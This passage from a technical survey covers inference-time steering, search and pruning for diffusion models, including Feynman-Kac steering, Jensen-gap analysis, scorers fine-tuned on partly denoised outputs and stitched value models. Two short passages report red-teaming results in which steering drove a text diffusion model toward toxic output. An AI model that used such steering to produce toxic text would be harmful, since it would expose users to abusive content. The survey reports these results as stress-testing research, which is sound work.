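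Bansal and colleagues judged their text-guided images comparable to those of a generator trained on captions. In *Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons*, however, Yeh, Lee and Chen (2025) later found that CLIP-guided universal guidance took 55 minutes, compared with 5 seconds for unguided Stable Diffusion, and scored lower on all four of their measures of aesthetics and human preference.

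### Feynman-Kac steering

Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, use the denoised estimate without its gradient. Their Feynman-Kac (FK) steering aims to draw images from the generator's distribution reweighted by exp(λ r(x_0)), where λ sets the strength of the reward. It runs k candidates, or particles, side by side:

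1. Denoise all k candidates with a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step.
2. At a few scheduled steps, compute each candidate's x̂_0 and score it.
3. Convert the scores into weights, called potentials, and draw k candidates with replacement in proportion to the weights.
4. Continue denoising. The fresh noise makes copies of the same candidate diverge.

The potentials must multiply to exp(λ r(x_0)) over the whole run. One choice is exp(λ(current score − previous score)), whose factors telescope to the required product if the starting score is set to zero. Another uses the highest score so far and divides out the earlier factors at the end. Because the product is fixed, errors in the intermediate scores do not affect the final distribution in the limit of infinitely many candidates, whereas DPS has no comparable correction.

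With four candidates, scoring errors strongly affect which ones are copied. Singhal and colleagues set λ = 10 and use ImageReward as the scorer, which ranges from −2 to 2. Under the highest-score rule, an overestimate of 0.2 makes a candidate e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to be copied at the first resampling.

They steered several versions of Stable Diffusion and measured the results on GenEval, an automatic test of how faithfully images follow their prompts:

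| Generator | One image | Best of 4 finished images | FK steering with 4 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.441 | 0.546 | 0.549 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.649 |

FK steering did better in every row, but scoring only the finished images achieved 77 to 97% of its improvement over a single image. FK steering's advantage was much larger for a rare target. In a red-teaming test, Singhal and colleagues steered a text diffusion model towards toxic output. A separate classifier labelled 1.2% of the model's ordinary samples as toxic, compared with 8.1% for best-of-8 and 29.7% for FK steering with eight candidates. When successes are this rare, eight complete samples often include none, but resampling during generation can build on partial progress.

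Guiding generation with the scorer's gradient did worse than resampling. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, gradient guidance raised the average ImageReward score, the score used for guidance, from 0.19 to 0.67. It raised GenEval, which measures whether images match their prompts, only from 0.44 to 0.45, and took 20 seconds. FK steering, which uses resampling, reached 0.90 on ImageReward and 0.54 on GenEval in 8 seconds.

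*Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) adapts FK steering to flow models. *Constrained Particle Seeking* also avoids gradients, but for inverse problems where the derivative of the measurement operation is unavailable or hard to compute.

### The score of an average

Even with a perfect denoiser and a perfect scorer, r(x̂_0) can be wrong, because x̂_0 is an average of possible clean images, and its score generally differs from the average of those images' scores. This difference is called the Jensen gap.

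Suppose the clean value x_0 is +1 or −1 with equal chance given x_t, and the reward is r(x_0) = x_0². Both possible outcomes score 1, so the value function is 1, but the denoised estimate is their mean, 0, which scores 0. The error arises because the method keeps only the mean of the possible outcomes. Information loss cannot explain the error because the final score is certain, and distribution shift cannot explain it because the formula x² is also correct at 0.

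As noise falls, the score of the denoised estimate approaches the correct score, which is 1 at every time. In the flow schedule, the estimate in this example is tanh(α_t x_t / σ_t²). Its score, averaged over the noisy values that occur at each time, is 0.01 at t = 0.9, 0.16 at t = 0.7, 0.55 at t = 0.5 and 0.97 at t = 0.3.

For a smooth reward in general, a second-order expansion gives

E[ r(x_0) | x_t ] − r(x̂_0) ≈ ½ tr( H Cov[x_0 | x_t] ),

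where H is the matrix of second derivatives of r at x̂_0. The gap therefore depends on how curved the reward is and how much about the image remains open. A linear reward has no gap relative to the value function.

The gap can change which candidate a search keeps, because it is larger for candidates whose outcome is still uncertain. Suppose one candidate will end at +1 or −1, as above, and a rival will certainly end at 0.7. The rival's estimate scores 0.49 and the first candidate's scores 0, so the search keeps the rival, even though the first candidate's final score was certain to be 1. The same problem arises with a photograph in which a dog may end up facing left or right, if both versions would be good but their average is blurred.

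### Blurred estimates as unfamiliar inputs

A trained scorer may also misread the blur. Let r* be an ideal scorer that is right about every image, blurred ones included, and let r be a trained scorer that agrees with it on finished images. The total error then splits into two parts:

E[ r(x_0) | x_t ] − r(x̂_0) = ( E[ r*(x_0) | x_t ] − r*(x̂_0) ) + ( r*(x̂_0) − r(x̂_0) ).

The first bracket is the Jensen gap. The second is distribution shift, because the scorer was trained on sharp images and x̂_0 is a blurred average of many sharp images. The two are independent. For example, if the score is an image's mean brightness, the first bracket is zero because mean brightness is linear in the pixels. But a network trained to estimate brightness from sharp photographs could still be wrong about a blurred one, which would make the second bracket nonzero.

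The split in the error is less definite for qualities such as beauty, since people may disagree about the correct aesthetic score of a blurry image. Only the total error matters for a search, but the split matters for fixing the error. Making the predicted clean image look like a real photograph can remove the distribution shift and still misrepresent the range of possible outcomes.

Guidance adds a further difficulty because it needs the scorer's gradient. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compares scorers trained on clean images with scorers trained on noisy ones, and proves that averaging a loss bounded by C over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ_t limits its slope to C√(2/π)/σ_t. A classifier trained on noisy images learns approximately such an average, so its gradient should be smooth when noise is high.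 A clean-image classifier has no such limit, even when its input is a denoised estimate. But the proof concerns the ideal average, and a trained network may still have the fine ripples that Sahu and colleagues constructed.

Shen and colleagues illustrated the difference without a diffusion model. They started from random backgrounds and took 1,000 steps along a classifier's gradient towards a chosen bird. This produced recognisable birds with the noise-trained classifier but not with an ordinary ResNet-50. They also guided an ImageNet generator with ResNet-50 and found that the classifier's loss oscillated while the noise was high, then dropped quickly. The loss also became low in a run that failed to produce the intended indigo bird, so a good score on the denoised estimate does not show that guidance has worked.

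Work on inverse problems also finds the largest errors at high noise. *Solving General Noisy Inverse Problem via Posterior Sampling* (2024) derives that the DPS gradient is inaccurate early in generation and accurate late. In its example, the DPS image was still blank at step 900, near the start of sampling, while the paper's own method already showed the outline of a chicken. *DAPS++* (2025) cites recent findings that DPS behaves more like a search for the most probable image than a sampler of the images that fit the measurement.

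In practice, some of the error comes from the denoising network rather than from the DPS approximation. To separate the two sources, *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) runs DPS twice, once with learned components and once with an accurate reference sampler for the denoising problem. Any systematic error in the second run comes from the approximation.

Shen and colleagues propose two repairs that require no training. One averages the scorer's gradient over randomly shifted, resized, recoloured and partly masked copies of x̂_0, and the other adapts the size of each guidance step to the gradient. Together they raised the score for how well images match their prompts from 25.9, the best earlier method's result, to 27.7. The score came from a larger CLIP model than the one used for guidance. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that misleading gradients cannot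 be fully eliminated without training.

### Completing the image before scoring it

Monte Carlo rollouts avoid the average image. The sampler completes x_t several times with different random noise, scores the N finished images and averages the scores:

V(x_t) ≈ (1/N) Σ_i r(x_0^(i)).

For the soft value, the estimate is instead log( (1/N) Σ_i exp r(x_0^(i)) ). The scorer r is applied only to finished images x_0^(i), which avoids the blur and the Jensen gap that come from scoring a single averaged image.

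Rollouts take a lot of compute because each one runs the rest of the generation. Singhal and colleagues' schedule scores four candidates each time, with 80, 60, 40 and 20 steps left. With 16 rollouts per candidate, this would take 4 × 16 × (80 + 60 + 40 + 20) = 12,800 network evaluations, compared with 400 to generate the four images.

Rollouts are also noisy. If final scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average of four rollouts has a standard error of 0.5, and halving that error takes 16 rollouts. The soft value is harder to estimate because rare high scores dominate it. Suppose one completion in 100 scores 10 and the rest score 0. The soft value is about 5.4, but 96% of the time all four rollouts score 0, and so the estimate is 0.

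More rollouts did help in another of Singhal and colleagues' toxicity tests, on a text diffusion model that fills in masked words. With four candidates, raising the number of sampled completions for each from 4 to 16 increased the share of toxic texts from 29% to 40%, according to the separate classifier. Using eight candidates with four completions each increased it to 48%, so the extra computation helped more when it was used for candidates.

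Yeh and colleagues run a deterministic sampler from each candidate state to a single clean image and score that image. The image is sharp, so there is much less distribution shift, but it is only one of the possible outcomes. In the example with x_0 = ±1 and reward x², the sampler ends at +1 or −1, and the score of 1 is correct. If the reward is x, the score is +1 or −1 even when the two outcomes are equally likely and the expected reward is 0, whereas the denoised estimate correctly scores 0.

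They measured how far the score of the completion was from the value function at different noise levels, given here as the standard deviation of the noise. The table shows the standard deviation of the difference:

| Method of completion | Time | Noise 0.5 | Noise 3 | Noise 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-step sampler | 1.94 s | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 4-step sampler | 0.41 s | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
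| 1-step consistency model | 0.18 s | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

A consistency model is trained to jump from a noisy image to the end of the deterministic path in one step. It was the least accurate of the three, but its speed allowed more steering steps. Yeh and colleagues' method, Demon, combines 16 noise samples at each step, giving positive weight to those with above-average scores and negative weight to the others. Within five minutes on one graphics card, Demon reached an aesthetic score of 6.72 with the ordinary sampler and 7.27 with the consistency model. Best-of-N reached about 6.5 after more than ten minutes and 800 scored images. Because the same aesthetic model did the steering and the grading, these figures show more effective optimisation, not necessarily better images.

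### Choosing when to score

In *Ψ-Sampler*, Yoon, Min and colleagues (2025) apply the scorer before denoising begins. They argue that rewards have less influence in later steps, as the sampler adds less fresh noise, so a search should start from promising initial noise. Their method makes small changes to the starting noise, guided by the gradient of the reward on the predicted clean image, and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that keeps the noise realistic. The selected starting points then go into a particle sampler similar to FK steering. In tests on object layout, object counts and aesthetics, this achieved higher rewards than starting the same sampler from random noise.

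Tweedie's formula gives the same exact denoised estimate for every sample of pure noise, so scoring that estimate should be useless. Yoon and colleagues rely on distilled generators, which are retrained to reach a clean image in very few steps along straighter paths. A distilled generator's first prediction is much closer to the image that the particular noise will become than to an average over all images, so the method works best where the prediction is no longer a true Tweedie estimate.

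When a scorer supplies the reward for training a generator, developers can start from finished images, which a search does not have. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) note that one-step predictions are often inaccurate at high noise. They add a known noise sample to a clean image and reconstruct the image from the result, and they report that this gives a stable reward at every noise level.

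### The case for the workaround

The main argument for scoring the denoised estimate is that a new scorer can be used immediately with any generator that predicts clean images. DPS and universal guidance need the scorer to be differentiable, but FK steering does not. Bansal and colleagues argue from experiments that the estimate, though imperfect, is informative enough to guide generation. Its errors shrink as generation proceeds, so a search can avoid the worst of them by waiting. Singhal and colleagues do not resample until 20 of their 100 steps are complete. With this schedule and an unmodified scorer, Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.629 on GenEval, while Stable Diffusion XL, which has three times as many parameters, scored 0.557 without steering.

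Training on noisy inputs can still give better results. Singhal and colleagues steered an unconditional generator toward ImageNet classes, using gradients and resampling with four candidates. When the scorer rated denoised estimates, the average probability of the intended class in the finished images was 0.59 or 0.65, depending on the potential. With a classifier trained on noisy images, it was 0.88 for both potentials. Ma and colleagues found the opposite in a comparison that used FID. Class probability is higher for images that are easy to classify, even if they look less like real photographs, and neither comparison includes both measures. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* replaces the denoised estimate in DPS and FK steering with a learned value model, and reports better results with both methods.

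## Verifiers fine-tuned on half-denoised videos and images

Developers can also keep the denoised estimate as the scorer's input and fine-tune the scorer on such estimates, using the original scorer's ratings of the finished outputs as labels. This addresses the unfamiliar blur without changing the generator. Baraldi and colleagues did this for video, and Yu, Song and colleagues (2025) did it for images in *Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models*. Both groups first measured how badly the original scorers ranked unfinished outputs.

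### Early and final scores of the same video

Baraldi and colleagues generated videos in 50 steps with two text-to-video diffusion models, Latte and CogVideoX. At 15 points during generation, they decoded the denoised estimate into a video, scored it, and compared that score with the finished video's score.

They tested three scorers. VideoReward is a multimodal language model fine-tuned on human preferences, and its score is the sum of separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the prompt. VisionReward puts a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about the video to a multimodal model and combines the answers. The VBench ensemble is a weighted sum of five older measures, including an aesthetic predictor and a motion estimator. The table gives Pearson's coefficient between early and final scores:

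| Generator and scorer | 5% of steps | 15% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latte, VideoReward | −0.02 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Latte, VisionReward | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Latte, VBench ensemble | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| CogVideoX, VideoReward | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| CogVideoX, VisionReward | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| CogVideoX, VBench ensemble | −0.03 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

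Squaring the coefficient gives the share of the variation in final scores that a linear prediction from the early score explains. For VideoReward on Latte, that share is 5% after 15% of the denoising steps and 83% after half of them.

CogVideoX videos become predictable much sooner, which Baraldi and colleagues attribute to faster denoising. A rule such as "wait until 20% of the steps are done" therefore doesn't transfer between generators. The scorers are harder to compare, because each coefficient relates a scorer's early output to its own final output. VisionReward's lower coefficients may mean it judges blurred video badly, or that its questions concern details that appear late.

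### Fine-tuning on 1,000 pairs

Baraldi and colleagues chose VideoReward for fine-tuning because it had the strongest early correlations. They prepared the training data as follows:

1. Generate two videos from the same prompt with different starting noise, for 1,000 such pairs.
2. Score both finished videos with the original VideoReward and record which one is better on each of its three qualities.
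3. Take the early versions of the same two videos, at six points from 5 to 30% of the steps for Latte and at 5 and 10% for CogVideoX.
4. Train VideoReward on the early versions with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the recorded winners as labels.

They trained with LoRA, which freezes the network's weights and learns a correction to them. The correction has few parameters, which suits a small dataset.

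Some labels will look wrong at the time of scoring, because the video that seems worse 10% of the way through denoising may finish ahead. This is intended, since the labels train the scorer to predict the final ranking. With enough data, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the difference between two early scores equals the log-odds that the first video will finish with the higher score. The tuned scorer therefore gives similar scores to two videos that are about equally likely to finish ahead.

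On a validation set of 120 samples from Latte, Pearson's coefficient changed as follows:

| Share of steps completed | Original VideoReward | Fine-tuned VideoReward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.12 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 15% | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 25% | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The original scorer's 0.09 at 15% is lower than the 0.23 in the first experiment, but a coefficient near zero has a standard error of about 0.09 in a sample of this size. The rise from 0.09 to 0.50 is too large to be due to chance. On CogVideoX, fine-tuning raised the coefficient from 0.18 to 0.47 at 5% of the steps and from 0.62 to 0.69 at 10%.

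Both versions of VideoReward scored the same estimates, so information loss cannot explain the original's failure at 15%. The estimates contained evidence about the final score that the original did not use, and fine-tuning on 1,000 pairs was enough for it to use some of that evidence. The experiment can't show whether the remaining error at 15% comes from the scorer or from features of the video that were still undecided.

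At 30% of the steps, the fine-tuned scorer did slightly worse than the original on all three correlation measures. The drop in Pearson's coefficient, from 0.63 to 0.59, is well within sampling error, so the safest conclusion is that fine-tuning no longer helped by then.

The tuned scorer's coefficient also barely changes between 5% and 25% of the steps, which is strange because the estimate is much clearer at 25%. If the validation set mixes prompts, the scorer may partly be detecting which prompts Latte handles well. That works equally well at both points but does not help a search. Training on pairs that share a prompt does not directly reward this ability, but it does not remove it either.

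### Beam search and successive halving

Baraldi and colleagues then used the tuned scorer in three search methods, including beam search and greedy search. Beam search keeps b partly denoised videos. At each step, it draws k versions of each video's next state, each with different fresh noise. It then scores the denoised estimates of all b × k versions and keeps the best b. Greedy search is beam search with b = 1. Both need a sampler that adds noise during denoising, so they were used only on Latte.

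Successive halving also works with a deterministic sampler. It starts from many noise samples, scores the candidates after every 5% of the steps and discards the lower-scoring half each time. When only one is left, the generator finishes denoising it.

The tuned scorer handled the first 30% of the steps on Latte and the first 10% on CogVideoX, and the original VideoReward took over from there. The prompts came from MSR-VTT, a collection of captioned clips, and from three sets in the DEVIL benchmark with little, moderate or much motion. With three computing budgets for each set, every method has 12 results before fine-tuning and 12 after. The table summarises them in VideoReward points:

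| Search | Results that rose with fine-tuning | Average change | Results above best-of-N, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latte, greedy search | 12 of 12 | +0.26 | 8, then 9 |
| Latte, beam search | 10 of 12 | +0.27 | 10, then 11 |
| Latte, successive halving | 6 of 12 | +0.03 | 0, then 0 |
| CogVideoX, successive halving | 10 of 12 | +0.18 | 6, then 9 |

The largest gain was for beam search on MSR-VTT with 1,200 denoising evaluations. Baraldi and colleagues report it as 1.13 points, but the two entries in their results table, 0.15 and 1.18, differ by 1.03. Beam search did worse with the tuned scorer than with the original in two cases, by 0.17 points on the low-motion prompts at the largest budget and by 0.05 on the moderate-motion prompts at the smallest.

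Individual scores are unreliable. When the budget for best-of-N on the low-motion prompts rose from 500 to 1,200 evaluations, its score fell from 0.21 to −0.09, although choosing from 24 videos instead of 10 cannot lower the expected maximum. Beam search with the tuned scorer fell from 1.18 to 0.83 on MSR-VTT when its budget grew from 1,200 to 2,000. Scores can therefore change by 0.3 points without any change of method. The consistent direction of the greedy and beam results is better evidence than the size of any one gain.

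The budgets also count only denoising evaluations. With 1,200 of these, best-of-24 calls VideoReward 24 times, while beam search decodes and scores a video for nearly every evaluation, making about 1,200 calls to a multimodal language model.

Successive halving on Latte lost to best-of-N at every budget and on every set of prompts, with either scorer. Baraldi and colleagues blame the weak correlation in the first half of generation, and the schedule shows why that matters so much. Starting from 64 candidates, the method has 8 left at 15% of the steps and one left at 30%. All its decisions fall in the period when the scorer is least reliable. The search takes

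2.5 × (64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2) + 35 = 350

denoising evaluations, as many as seven finished videos.

Under a simple model, picking the best of 64 candidates by one early score beats picking the best of seven finished videos only if the correlation ρ between early and final scores exceeds about 0.58. The model assumes that the two scores are jointly normal for a given prompt. The early winner's expected final score is then 2.34ρ standard deviations above the average, where 2.34 is the expected maximum of 64 standard normal variables. The expected score of the best of seven finished videos is 1.35 standard deviations above the average. Repeated scoring should lower the threshold somewhat. The tuned scorer's correlation of 0.5 is in the range where the two methods are close, but the original's 0.23 is far below the threshold. On CogVideoX, the original scorer already reaches a correlation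 of 0.55 at 10% of the steps, and successive halving was competitive there from the start.

### Self-distillation and the curriculum

Yu and colleagues worked with Flux.1-dev, a text-to-image flow model with a deterministic sampler. They noticed that, on partly denoised images, the original reward models favored simple, cartoonish pictures with strong edges, which already look complete at that stage. Images that would end up far more detailed scored low because their fine detail had not yet appeared, so a search would discard them.

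To correct this, they generated four images for each of 5,000 prompts, decoded the denoised estimates at several steps, and scored each finished image with the original reward model. They then trained a copy of that model to predict the finished image's score from the estimate, using a squared-error loss. This is a form of self-distillation, since the original model supplies the training targets for its copy.

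The squared-error loss uses more information from the target scores than Baraldi and colleagues' pairwise labels, which are the same whether a pair's final scores differ by 0.01 or by 2. Yu and colleagues compared the two losses on ImageReward with a 20-step sampler. The pairwise (Bradley-Terry) loss gave slightly better rankings in the first four steps, and squared error did better from step 5 on. At step 6, Kendall's coefficient was 0.529 for the pairwise loss and 0.544 for squared error.

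Very noisy estimates are hard to learn from, so Yu and colleagues trained on nearly clean estimates first and moved gradually to noisier ones, saving a separate set of weights at each step. They compared this curriculum with alternatives that had the same number of training epochs. The table shows Kendall's coefficient between early and final rankings at five of the 20 steps:

| Training of ImageReward | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 6 | Step 10 | Step 15 |
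|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Each step separately | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Curriculum | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| All steps at once, larger network | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Curriculum, larger network | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The larger networks have extra layers that take the denoising step as an input. One network trained on all steps at once matched curriculum training at step 6 but was worse than the untrained scorer at step 15, so learning to score noisy estimates made it somewhat less accurate on clear ones.

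Fine-tuning helped most in the middle of generation. A Kendall coefficient of 0.37 means that about 69% of pairs keep their order, and a coefficient of 0.54 means that about 77% do. No form of training helped much at step 1, even though the starting noise determines the final Flux image. At step 15, the estimate is so close to the finished image that the original scorer needs almost no correction.

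The evidence for the curriculum is weaker than the evidence for fine-tuning. In a second test, with 35 steps and 20 images for each of 100 new prompts, plain fine-tuning raised Kendall's coefficient at step 7 from 0.258 to 0.396. Adding the curriculum lowered it to 0.368, and the two versions were nearly equal at steps 14 and 21. More varied training images helped a little more reliably. Yu and colleagues obtained them with a technique they call Repel, which during the first few steps pushes apart the internal features of images generated in parallel.

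A scorer trained on Flux estimates also worked on other generators. At step 7 it raised the coefficient from 0.253 to 0.351 on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 0.274 to 0.361 on Stable Diffusion XL. Each gain was roughly 60% of the gain on Flux. The scorer's input is always a decoded image, and partly denoised images from different generators have much in common because the generators all form coarse structure first.

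### The pruning budget

Yu and colleagues use the scorer to prune. They start many candidates, stop at fixed steps to score the denoised estimates, keep the best fraction and finish only the survivors. The saving depends on how early and how hard they prune. With 20 steps, a search that keeps 30% of the candidates after step 6 takes

6 + 0.3 × 14 = 10.2

denoising steps per candidate, compared with 20 for best-of-N. It can start nearly twice as many candidates for the same amount of denoising.

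Each check adds a pass through the decoder and the scorer. If f_i is the share of candidates still running in stage i, n_i the number of steps in that stage, d the cost of a step and v the cost of a check, the cost per starting candidate is

Σ_i f_i ( n_i d + v ).

For Flux, a denoising step takes 9.93 trillion floating-point operations (TFLOPs), decoding takes 1.24 and ImageReward takes 0.07. The schedule above takes 103 TFLOPs per candidate, compared with 200 for a finished and scored image, so the checks hardly reduce the saving. On Stable Diffusion XL, a denoising step takes 5.98 TFLOPs and decoding takes 4.97. A check therefore takes almost as much computation as another step, and the same schedule needs 54% of the computation of best-of-N, compared with 52% on Flux. Frequent checks, a large multimodal scorer or a generator with very few steps would reduce the saving much more.

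Two papers try to avoid the computation and errors involved in scoring estimates. *LatSearch* (2026) trains a video scorer on partly denoised latents, which removes the decoding step. *CachedSearch* (2026) uses caching to draft every candidate video with less computation. It scores these drafts, rather than intermediate states, with ImageReward, then generates the winner again from the same starting noise at full quality.

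In their main experiments, Yu and colleagues halved the number of candidates after steps 7, 14, 21 and 28 of 35. This takes an average of 13.6 steps per starting candidate, so the computation needed to generate six finished images is enough to start with about 15 candidates. They used the fine-tuned scorers for the first three cuts and the original scorer for the last cut and the final choice.

The benefit depends on whether the best candidate survives the cut. Yu and colleagues measured how often it did, averaging over cuts that kept between 10% and 90% of the candidates. At step 7, the best candidate survived 71% of the time with the original scorer and 81% with the fine-tuned one. Random cuts would have kept it about half the time.

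### What fine-tuning added to the search

Yu and colleagues first published the method as TTSnap in November 2025. That version reports relative gains over best-of-N of 14.6 to 16.6% when noise-aware scorers did the pruning, but only 1.8 to 3.3% when the original scorers did. It needed 2,400 TFLOPs to match the reward that best-of-N reached with 4,000. On the 20-step schedule above, 2,400 TFLOPs cover 23 candidates with pruning, and 4,000 cover 20 finished images, so the rewards should be about equal if pruning rarely discarded the best candidate.

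The later version adds Repel to the search and compares its parts with the best rival search method at the same cost:

| Method | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 0.3114 | 22.89 | 1.163 |
| Best rival search | 0.3331 | 23.59 | 1.534 |
| Pruning with the original scorer | 0.3338 | 23.63 | 1.582 |
| Pruning with the fine-tuned scorer | 0.3349 | 23.72 | 1.820 |
| Pruning with the original scorer, plus Repel | 0.3409 | 23.56 | 1.603 |
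| Fine-tuned scorer plus Repel | 0.3443 | 23.67 | 1.843 |

HPS and PickScore are two more models of human preference. In each comparison, the same model chose the images and graded them. Pruning with the original scorer produced a gain over a single image that was 3 to 13% larger than the best rival's. With the fine-tuned scorer, the gain was larger than the best rival's by 8% on HPS, 19% on PickScore and 77% on ImageReward. On HPS, Repel contributed more than fine-tuning did, but it slightly lowered the PickScore result.

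The ImageReward result is larger than pruning should allow. A search that only discards candidates cannot do better than the best image in its pool. If the scores for one prompt are roughly normal, the best of 15 is on average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean and the best of six is 1.27 above it, so perfect pruning would increase the gain by 37%. More accurate ranking alone cannot explain the excess, which may be due to chance or an unusual distribution of scores.

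According to the abstract, the method achieves around twice the improvement of the best existing method. In the main comparison, the complete method's gain over a single image was 1.57 times that of best-of-6 on HPS, 1.14 times on PickScore and 1.76 times on ImageReward. The result closest to double was 1.91 times, on ImageReward, when the three models chose the images jointly.

Pruning also did better than methods that resample during generation. On Flux, Feynman-Kac steering with a noise-adding sampler scored 1.336 on ImageReward, while best-of-6 scored 1.385. Such methods need fresh noise, which lowers the quality of Flux's images. Even with three times as many steps, the noise-adding sampler scored lower than the deterministic one.

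### Scores and human judgement

In both experiments, the same scorer supplies the training targets, makes the selection and grades the result. This fairly tests whether fine-tuning repaired the forecast. But if VideoReward overrates some kind of finished video, fine-tuning trains it to recognise that kind earlier, the search finds more of them, and the reported score rises. Such failures occurred in Yu and colleagues' search, which favoured elaborate backgrounds and figures with oversized heads. It also failed on the prompt "A big metal bed frame with no mattress on it", because the reward models often ignore negation.

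*Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* supplies a human test of the pruning itself. It scores denoised estimates with the original ImageReward, without fine-tuning. The search starts eight candidates, keeps four after 25% of the steps and two after 50%, and costs as much as four finished images. Recruited annotators then answered whether each image matched its prompt, with three answers per image and the majority deciding. The table compares their verdicts with the average ImageReward score:

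| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5: ImageReward | Images judged to match | Stable Diffusion XL: ImageReward | Images judged to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | −0.16 | 43.1% | 0.43 | 53.1% |
| Best of 4 | 0.66 | 59.4% | 1.10 | 68.2% |
| Feynman-Kac steering | 0.64 | 56.9% | 1.19 | 67.6% |
| DSearch | 0.78 | 51.4% | 1.19 | 64.9% |
| Progressive pruning | 0.83 | 62.4% | 1.22 | 71.3% |

DSearch, a tree search that branches from promising intermediate states, beat best-of-4 on ImageReward with both generators. But annotators accepted its images less often than best-of-4's, by 8 percentage points with the older generator and 3 with the newer. A higher score from the selecting model is therefore weak evidence that people would approve of the result. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* argues that pruning is less prone to this problem because it doesn't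 change how each candidate is generated and only chooses which ones to finish.

Pruning scored highest with the annotators on both generators, beating best-of-4 by 3.0 and 3.1 points, and also on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where 84.1% of its images matched, compared with 83.1% for best-of-4. With 553 images per method, a difference of 3 points is only about one standard error if the two sets of images are treated as independent samples, so the consistent direction across the three generators is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

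The original scorer was adequate for these cuts. The best of eight candidates survived the first cut about 80% of the time, and the best of four survived the second about 90% of the time. When the best one was lost, one nearly as good usually remained. With the two stronger generators, each cut lowered the final ImageReward score by only about 0.01 on average. Fine-tuning helps less when a search waits until a quarter of the steps are complete, and is mainly useful for cutting earlier. The annotators saw no images chosen by a fine-tuned scorer, so their judgments support pruning on denoised estimates, but the evidence on the value of noise-aware training comes only from automatic scores.

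## Scorers that read the generator's noisy latents

Scoring a denoised estimate takes a full pass through each of the generator, the decoder and the scorer. A scorer that reads the noisy latent directly needs no decoder, but it needs layers that can extract an image's content from noise. The generator already has such layers because it learned to denoise images at every noise level, and doing that well requires features that describe the underlying image.

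Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DRM*, tested how useful these features are for scoring. They built a scorer from the layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, and trained it once starting from the generator's weights and once from random weights. After one epoch on 256 × 256 images, the scorer that started from the generator's weights agreed with people's choice of the better image in 71.9% of pairs from the HPDv3 benchmark, compared with 59.3% for the one that started from random weights. Training for three epochs raised the second figure only to 63.0%.

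*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiNa-LRM, a scorer built on the same generator. It averaged 70.3% on four such benchmarks with the generator's layers frozen and 71.5% with them fine-tuned, so most of the useful features were there before preference training. Neither experiment included a network pretrained on noisy images for another purpose, so they do not show that learning to generate is the only way to obtain such features.

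### Joining a generator to a reward model

*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* presents StitchVM, which connects the early layers of a generator to the late layers of an existing reward model. If u is the first i layers of the generator, r the layers of the reward model from layer j on, and s a small connecting network, the score of a noisy latent z_t is

V(z_t) = r( s( u(z_t) ) ).

The join works only if the generator's features at layer i can be turned into the features that the reward model expects at layer j. To find a suitable pair of layers, the search takes 200 clean images, adds a random amount of noise to the latent of each, and records the generator's features as the columns of a matrix F. It runs the reward model on the same images without noise and records its features as the columns of G. The best linear map from one to the other minimises ‖WF − G‖² and has a closed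 form,

W = G F⁺,

where F⁺ is the pseudoinverse of F. Because G comes from clean images, W predicts clean features from noisy ones. The search computes W for every candidate pair of layers and keeps the pair with the smallest error, which takes about an hour on one graphics card.

The fitting error can rule out bad joins but does not identify the best one. In a test with CLIP, the image-text model, every join was also trained in full and then used to match images with captions. Joins beyond CLIP's early blocks had about ten times the fitting error of the early joins, and their accuracy after training was below 5%, compared with around 49% for the early joins. Among the first four blocks, the error hardly predicted accuracy. The join with the lowest error reached 48.3%, and the most accurate reached 49.7%.

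Fine-tuning then adjusts the connecting network and the reward model's remaining layers while the generator's layers stay frozen. The training data are unlabelled images with added noise, and the training target is the original reward model's output on the clean version of each image. For CLIP or the human-preference model HPSv2, the whole procedure takes about 10 GPU-hours at 512 × 512 pixels and 24 to 32 at 1024 × 1024.

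Regressing on the clean score would train the stitched model to output the value function. In practice, StitchVM's training for CLIP and HPSv2 matches the reward model's internal features and its image embedding, a vector of length 1 whose dot product with the prompt's embedding c gives the score. This changes the target slightly. Let m be the average embedding of the clean images compatible with z_t. For a predicted embedding e of length 1, the expected squared error is

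E[ ‖e − e_clean‖² | z_t ] = 2 − 2 e · m,

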